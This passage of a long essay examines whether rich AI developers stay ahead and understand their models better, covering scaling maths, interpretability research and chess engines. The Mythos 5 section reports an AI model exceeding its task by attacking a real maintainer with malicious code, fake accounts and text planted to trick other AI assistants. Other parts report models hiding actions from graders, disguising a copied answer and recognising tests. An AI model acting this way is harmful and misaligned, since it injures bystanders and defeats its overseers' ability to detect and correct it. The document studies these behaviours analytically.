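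The small developer in the example does not reach the frontier. It goes through the same levels of loss as the leader, but at 56% of the speed (ln 4 divided by ln 12). The leader reaches a loss of 0.5 after 1.9 years and the small developer after 3.3, a delay of about a year and a half. For a loss of 0.1, the times are 6.2 and 11.1 years, a delay of almost five years. A government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous ability spreads should care about this delay, which grows even as the gap in loss shrinks.

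The delay depends on the leader's spending continuing to grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue. If the leader's extra growth stopped after five years, the leader would keep 243 times the small developer's compute, and the small developer would stay about four years behind.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which regulators need to watch only a few large developers, and those developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They suggest that a careful organisation might improve safety by investing heavily to reach such models early, but add that the same window lets a small group accumulate power. They don't expect the protection that comes from limiting compute to last.

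Gundlach and colleagues have doubts about the argument. It assumes that all models learn from the same kind of human text, but a model trained by reinforcement learning or on data it generated itself may be learning something else. Loss is a poor measure of what such a model learns because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Loss is also averaged over all text, which can hide important differences. Few of the words people write depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have only slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. The data they collected on actual models were mixed, since the gap narrowed for models in a fixed price range but not clearly for models of a fixed size.

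### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap closes can depend entirely on how one measures performance.

Let P(C) be performance at effective compute *C*, on some measure that changes smoothly and never falls as *C* rises. After *t* years, the small developer's compute is aᵗC₀ and the leader's is bᵗC₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. The measure is "meek" if P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero as *t* grows for every choice of *a*, *b* and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise.

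Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same least upper bound, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. The theorem covers any test scored from 0 to 100%, as well as loss, which cannot fall below L₀.

For measures without an upper bound, the gap closes if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

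In words, performance has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem also requires that the slope of P against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out measures that keep speeding up and slowing down. The example with growth of 4 and 12 shows where the first condition comes from. The difference in log *C* is *t* × ln 3, which grows forever, but the difference in log log *C* is ln(ln 12 / ln 4), or about 0.58, in every year. So log log *C* is the borderline case, where the gap neither grows nor closes.

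The function log log *C* grows extremely slowly. In base ten, raising compute from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ operations, far more than anyone could ever perform, raises it only from 1 to 2. Very few useful measures without a ceiling are likely to grow more slowly.

The difficulty is that people can often measure the same ability either on a scale with a ceiling or on one that may have none. Chess players can be given strength ratings so that, if there are no draws, a player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined rating. A player rated 99 then beats a player rated 1 in 99% of games, and an engine rated 999 beats the same opponent in 99.9%. Someone who only wants to beat that opponent will hardly notice the difference, but the engine wins 91% of its games against the player rated 99. The win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, while the strength rating may have no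 limit. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so small budgets have already caught up for anyone who wants only that.

Reliability works the same way. Tucker and colleagues had already observed that a system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. The success rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the average error-free run becomes about ten times as long, which makes the system much more valuable to customers who need long runs.

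The same difference appears in long tasks. If a task has many steps and each step has a small chance of failing, halving that chance doubles the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose the chance of failure is proportional to the model's loss. In the worked example, the leader's loss after ten years is about a fifth of the small developer's, so its models can handle tasks about five times as long. After twenty years they can handle tasks 27 times as long, although the gap in loss has almost disappeared. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern in what they describe as stylised estimates, which project measured trends from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 2040. The leader's advantage on tasks of a fixed length (four minutes, one hour or four hours) rises and then fades, while its advantage in the length of task it can manage keeps growing.

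Some dangerous abilities, like the short tasks, have a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds little. Small developers will eventually have models with that ability if costs keep falling. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit at once or how quickly an attack adapts to defenses, have no obvious ceiling, and the largest spenders may keep their lead there. Safety tests can mislead in the same way. Models might misbehave in a smaller share of tests each year while the harm from each incident grows, so expected harm could rise even as test scores improve.

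These results concern the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that convergence could take long enough for the leaders to dominate in the meantime. Secret methods would delay convergence further, but the gap on a bounded measure still closes eventually as long as some progress reaches everyone.

### Where understanding would come in

None of these equations has a term for how well a developer understands its model's internals or failures. Engineering know-how is partly included in f_a, but the basic version gives every developer the same f_a, as if a newcomer with $1 billion could train a model as well as an established laboratory. Two developers with equal budgets and methods occupy the same point on the graph, even if only one can predict where its model will go wrong.

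The equations therefore support the claim that the largest spenders reach the frontier first. They don't show that these developers understand their systems best, which would require understanding to increase with spending. Pilz and colleagues give some reasons to think it does, since large developers attract leading researchers and some have safety teams. Those are good reasons to expect a rich developer to know more than a poor one, but they don't show that it knows enough about its own newest model, which in the worked example has twelve times the effective compute of the previous year's model.

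Adding understanding to the equation could change the conclusion. In the earlier invented example, what a team could build depended on its researcher-years multiplied by units of compute. If the leader's compute advantage tripled every year, it could halve its research staff every year and still pull further ahead of a rival that kept all its staff. The frontier would stay with the largest spender, but with less understanding behind it each year.

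## The argument that no developer understands its systems well

Both arguments so far depend on differences in how well developers understand their systems. A third argument is that even the best-funded laboratories know so little about how their models work that it hardly matters which developer leads. People who hold this view can still be hopeful, because developers and outsiders can also use cheap compute to study models.

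### What people inside the laboratories say

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, light and a trellis but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Because developers can't see the resulting mechanisms, they struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

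More recent statements are about control as well as understanding. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). A month later Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, thought the field had no reliable way to align its systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

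*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Its sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, and others want to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is a fair point about Anthropic's own practice, since in August *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) had described an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data.

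These people have better access to the models than anyone else, and companies seldom gain by admitting ignorance. But Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the internal tests. Trouble controlling a model also doesn't prove that its developer understands it poorly. An incident that outsiders investigated in detail is better evidence.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well AI models could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on and turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's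 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

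Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was a reasonable mistake. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task. Each piece suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a second program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

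With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's arguments were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that help finish a task, whether or not they are true. They could not confirm this without more information about Anthropic's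 training.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was, and ran eight models through them about 3,300 times in all.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
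| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Even the zeros are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry one out. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether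 better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra is even harder to judge because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected this. In its own behavioural tests, it had found Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. Opus 4.8 might have attacked more given longer, though, because it reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs. Anthropic's tests also covered many other kinds of behaviour, but they gave little warning of this one.

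### Looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network computes and how. In early work on image models, they found single neurons (the network's processing units) with recognisable functions. One detected cars, partly based on whether wheel detectors were active lower in the picture. By contrast, Amodei describes most neurons in language models as mixtures of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers explained this by superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

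To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activity. It approximates the activity at any moment as a sum:

activity ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes nearly all the *f*s to zero, so that a few patterns, known as features, account for what the network is doing. Many features match something a person can name, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Researchers can check a feature by changing its strength. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

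Features combine into circuits. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Anthropic had also traced only a small number of circuits.

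These methods have already been of some use on a frontier model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve. It submitted that answer but widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Features that the researchers associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Such evidence matters most when a model's written reasoning leaves something out. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts another training episode, in which the model worked out how to hide its actions from the grader without writing that reasoning down.

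### What it costs, and who can do it

Recording a network's activity needs only forward passes, which take about a third of the compute of training on the same text. In a hypothetical case where a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and researchers record its activity on 10 billion, the recording takes about 1/3,000 of the training compute. Training the sparse autoencoder and having an AI model label millions of features take more compute. But Amodei thinks many parts of interpretability research don't need huge computing resources, and he encourages academics and independent researchers to take it up.

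The second network may not be necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, but with later improvements in network design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are.

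Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Others have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features can. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

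Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by only 2.9%.

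*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test from one model to 23 open models, using the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed was about 20 times as high. Anyone trying to follow what a model does with a single token therefore has more neurons to examine as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

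Critics doubt that describing neurons tells researchers much about a model. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because knowing the main job of most neurons is much less than knowing what they compute together. Tigges and colleagues can predict when a neuron will fire, but nobody has shown that descriptions of neurons would have predicted an attack on a stranger's software project.

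Outsiders could do much of this work because the weights were open, and the work is good evidence that people outside the largest laboratories can understand these systems. The results may not carry over to frontier models, though. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on closed models whose designs are secret.

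### Whether understanding keeps pace

In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and capability. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

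It's hard to say whether understanding or capability is ahead, because there is no agreed unit of understanding to compare with benchmark scores. The neuron research progressed rapidly in 2026, and AI agents now write and test many of the descriptions, so this work should get cheaper as compute does. But agents also speed up the development of the models that researchers are trying to understand. Researchers also have trouble keeping up with what models can do. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult hacking environment AISI had built.

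Theory also lags behind practice. Reinforcement learning was already a standard part of training in December 2026, when van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If they are right, developers can use this in future training runs, but they trained the current models without it.

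### What the largest laboratories know more about

Having more money gives a developer only some of the four kinds of understanding. Large laboratories have much more engineering know-how than a newcomer, since they have trained frontier models and keep many of their methods secret. They have no comparable lead in theory of the task, because nobody has a theory of language or thought from which they could derive a model's behaviour.

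The large laboratories' main advantage in understanding their models' internals is access. Anthropic can examine its own closed models at every stage of training, and outsiders can't. Its interpretability methods are less exclusive, as Goodfire's work shows. Even with access, some questions remain in dispute, such as why the newer Claude models attacked less.

Knowledge of failures depends more on resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for earlier cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a fourth, from January, which it found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, without finding anything else as serious. A small developer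 could hardly afford such a search, and might not have kept the records. But the search was for past failures, and the hardest part of knowing a system's failures is predicting them.

The third view is therefore right that understanding is poor everywhere, but it doesn't follow that all developers are equally ignorant. Two owners of the stone-piling machine may both know no statics, but if one has tested its bridges with 10,000 carts and recorded every collapse, and the other has tested with only ten, travellers have good reason to care which owner built the bridge they are crossing.

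### Whether testing can make up for it

Perhaps developers don't need to understand much if they test enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked, relying on what happened to patients. Tests of AI models do find problems. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that it attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). More reassuringly, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed instances of four frontier models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

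However, unlike aspirin in a trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends. Interpretability could help detect this. Monitoring a model after release can also fail. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's bad reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

If testing can stand in for understanding, who develops a system matters more than the third view implies, because testing takes money, staff and a willingness to delay a release. Outside testers reduce these differences between developers. AISI, which is not a developer, uncovered the worst of Mythos 5's behaviour and could run the same scenarios on a newcomer's model.

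Containing a model depends even less on understanding it. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, which protects people outside the test whatever a model tries to do. Developers can't withhold that access when customers want an agent that works online.

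## Chess and Go: did computing power replace knowledge of the game?

Chess is one of the oldest tests of whether computing power can replace knowledge of the game, because programmers began working on it in the late 1940s. Go programs became strong much later, and the best of them turned out to have a weakness that even an amateur can understand.

### Search and evaluation

Most chess programs follow a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, explains it in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, scoring the final positions +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and working backwards with two rules:

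value on the program's turn = highest value among the positions it can move to

value on the opponent's turn = lowest value among the positions the opponent can move to

Chess has far too many possible games for a program to examine them all, so it looks only a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. Looking ahead is called search. The estimate is called evaluation, and programs usually express it in pawns. Suppose a program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between a position worth +3 to the program and one worth −2. After the second, the choice is between +1 and 0. A good opponent would choose −2 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the program should play the second.

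A chess program uses most of its compute to search through possible moves and most of its chess knowledge to evaluate the resulting positions. A deeper search can make up for a cruder evaluation, because a bad move often becomes obvious a few turns later, such as when it loses the queen. Programs can therefore reach the same playing strength with different combinations of compute and knowledge.

Even a fast search depends on good methods, though. With alpha-beta pruning, a program that has found one strong reply to a bad move doesn't look at the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu estimates that pruning sped it up by a factor of up to 40 billion. Quiescence search follows captures past the usual stopping point so that the program doesn't evaluate a position in the middle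 of an exchange. In an early measurement, this helped as much as searching four half-moves deeper (a half-move is one player's turn). Searching that much deeper normally means examining up to 1,000 times as many positions, while quiescence search only doubles to quadruples the number. Deep Blue's hardware would not have been nearly enough without these two methods, which take know-how about searching but little knowledge of chess strategy.

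### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by 3.5 games to 2.5. It had 480 custom chess chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. In Hsu's account, computing power was only part of the reason it won.

An earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Similarly, in 1984 the international master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, even though the two were about equally strong. Hsu concluded that speed was not enough against an opponent who could find gaps in the machine's chess knowledge. For the rematch, the team made chess knowledge the first priority and speed the second. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on knowledge instead.

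The resulting evaluation covered pawn structure, trapped pieces, control of squares and many other features. If a king had not yet castled, it estimated the king's safety separately for castling on each side and for staying in the centre, then combined the three estimates according to how easy castling would be. The circuits for the detailed part of the evaluation took up almost half the core of each chip. Hsu needed to know which features mattered to build this, but he didn't need to play chess well. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to improve the evaluation, and the team also adjusted the importance of various features between games.

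In early 1997 a bug slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC, yet the chip won all ten of its games against two of the best commercial programs. This suggests that its evaluation of positions contributed a lot to its strength. But the two sides were not using equal compute, because a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to match the chip's work on one position. A PC program with the same evaluation would have been extremely slow. In this case, more computing power let the builders use more knowledge of chess.

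### From hand-written to learned evaluation

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2018, used almost no human chess knowledge. Its neural network produces a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. A search uses both to decide which moves to explore, and the program plays the move it explored most.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). After each game, training adjusted the network's move predictions towards the moves that the search had explored most, and its predicted result towards the actual one. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. DeepMind's researchers still had to design the network, the search and the training, so the method replaced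 theory of the game but needed a great deal of engineering know-how.

The clearest case of replacement is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine developed by volunteers. For years it evaluated positions using chess concepts that experts had programmed and tuned by hand. In August 2020 the project added a neural network as an alternative, using a design invented by shogi programmers. The network takes basic information about the board as input. It was trained on millions of positions, each scored by a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate in one step what a search would have found. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. If the searches that produced the first training scores used the old evaluation, as seems likely, some human chess knowledge got into the network indirectly.

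Chess programmers measure improvement in Elo points. For a player with a rating advantage of *D* points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The version with the network played 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, winning 24,193, drawing 27,264 and losing 8,543. Its 63% score corresponds to an advantage of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on more processor threads, its advantage was 89 points.

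The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for another three years, partly because they hoped it would provide useful inputs for the network. It never did, and in 2023 they deleted the evaluation, along with about a quarter of the program's code. The message accompanying the change, Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, describes the old evaluation as probably the best of its class but no longer important for the engine's strength. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. By then Stockfish used the old evaluation only when one side was far ahead and a quick estimate mattered more than an accurate one. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, has a second neural network for those positions.

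With a learned evaluation, an engine therefore no longer needed decades of explicit chess theory to play strongly. But the volunteers who made the change had already built one of the strongest engines in the world by older methods, and they had to adapt a design from another game, generate the training data and write software to train the network.

### Testing in place of theory

Stockfish's developers can also improve the engine without knowing why an improvement works. They test a proposed change by having the new version play the old one on Fishtest, a shared testing system, to see whether the change helps.

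Testing a change to a chess engine takes an enormous number of games, because most changes make very little difference. Between evenly matched engines, an advantage of 2 Elo points raises the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for any grandmaster to detect by watching. To measure the effect of deleting the hand-written evaluation, the developers ran three tests of 100,000 games each. The first showed a loss of 2.35 points, plus or minus 1.1. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of games, so with 1,000 games it would have been about 11 points, too large to detect the loss.

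Most test games are short. Stockfish's take about 30 seconds, according to the discussion under Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). At that speed, one processor would need five weeks to play 100,000 games, but a thousand processors could finish in under an hour. Cheap compute has made this kind of testing possible. The method resembles Karpathy's autoresearch, except that people propose the changes.

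### Modern methods on old computers

Chess engines are unusually good for separating the effects of hardware and methods, because anyone can run an old program on a new computer or slow a new program down. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated older machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation, could search. On a desktop computer from 1997, it would still have had a rating of about 3,000, so IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. It fell to his level only on an Intel 486 chip from 1994.

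Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021, using measured search speeds instead of general ratings of processor speed. The new estimate, which Hippke considers more reliable, was that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1997. PC programs didn't actually reach that level until about 2006. The table gives some of the results, and each row has a quarter of the compute of the row above.

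| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

Kasparov's rating falls between the fourth and fifth rows, at roughly 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue searched about 500,000 times as many. This comparison is very rough because the two programs did different amounts of work on each position, and a rating against other engines doesn't translate exactly into a rating against people. The date is also uncertain. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search about 6,200 positions a second, so it would need 13 seconds to search 80,000, well within the three minutes or so that Kasparov's match allowed for each move. But a few years either way hardly affect the main point,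 that better methods let a desktop do what had once taken a supercomputer.

Stockfish 8 fits poorly with a simple reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, that computation beats built-in knowledge. It combined hand-written chess knowledge with an efficient search, which improved its play as much as several hundred to several hundred thousand times the hardware would have, depending on how one counts. Hippke's own estimate is 100 to 1,000 times. However, its developers refined it with mass testing that probably nobody could have afforded in 1994, even though a computer from that year could have run the program.

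Neural networks depend even more on later hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium. Larger networks might not run on such a machine.

The remaining dispute is about how much of the progress came from hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good processors for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast. That is five doublings from methods and about three from hardware.

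Running Stockfish 3 on eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 Elo points. That was 50% of the gap between it and the newer version on a rating list that included many other engines, but only 30% of the gap measured when Stockfish played its own older versions, because such matches exaggerate improvement. Hippke concludes that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and better methods the rest. The experiment used only very fast games, and the result might differ in longer ones, where extra compute brings smaller gains.

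The two shares aren't fully independent, either. Stockfish 13's developers trained its neural network on positions that computers had evaluated, and they chose many of the engine's other features through mass testing. Some of what Hippke counts as better methods is therefore knowledge that the developers obtained with compute.

The history of computer chess gives some support to the idea that cheap compute lets smaller developers reach the frontier. A volunteer project topped the rankings by 2021, more than two decades after IBM needed custom hardware to beat the world champion. But the argument that the largest spenders stay at the frontier depends on them continuing to spend, and a company has little reason to do so once its program has beaten the world champion.

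### What researchers know about the networks

Stockfish's old evaluation was code that a programmer could read, but researchers have had to work out what the neural networks compute.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They trained simple programs called probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, features such as whether a player had a passed pawn or how safe a king was. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activity than from the board itself, so the network must have been computing something related to them. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, also tracked what the network learned over time. At first its estimates of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important later.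 A second training run developed in much the same way.

Hand-written evaluations helped with this probing because they already contained computable definitions of many concepts. Code that adds almost nothing to an engine's strength can still help people understand the network that replaced it. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move, and McGrath and colleagues describe their results as far from a complete understanding. Schut and colleagues later worked in the opposite direction, extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters.

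Researchers have to change something inside a network to find out what it uses. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela's policy network, which can choose a move without any search. They suspected that the network had learned to look ahead, although nobody had programmed the network itself to do so. They collected about 22,500 hard puzzles that the network solved, made a small change to each board, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the network's activity at one square from the altered version into the original and measured how much less likely the right move became.

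The square that the player would move to on the following turn was unusually important. At one layer, replacing the network's activity at that square had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was from 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a part of the network that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A probe could identify the later square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a random network.

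This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions, though the researchers chose hard puzzles in which looking ahead should help and did not work out the network's full procedure. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the seventh half-move, the player's fourth turn, where the evidence was weak but measurable. Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line of play and treats different kinds of position differently. The experiments took only two days on a consumer graphics card.

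Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often computes a winning move but plays a different one. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it had the winning move in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 examples in which the usual signs of look-ahead were still present, including some checkmates in two.

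In 87% of the examples, the solution involved a sacrifice, where a player gives up a piece for something better. The network replaced the right move with a quiet one 68% of the time. Its later layers gave more weight to safe features of the position and less to aggressive ones, which probably works well in most games. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In normal play, Leela's search would usually lead it back to the right move.

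So researchers had correctly identified an important part of how the network works and still could not predict when it would fail. A closer look at the internals then revealed both the failures and a way to correct many of them. This is encouraging for interpretability research, but chess made the work easier because each puzzle had one clearly winning move and the researchers already knew what looking ahead in chess involves. The network they studied was also already very strong, so they learned how it worked well after it had learned to play.

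### How a weak player beats KataGo

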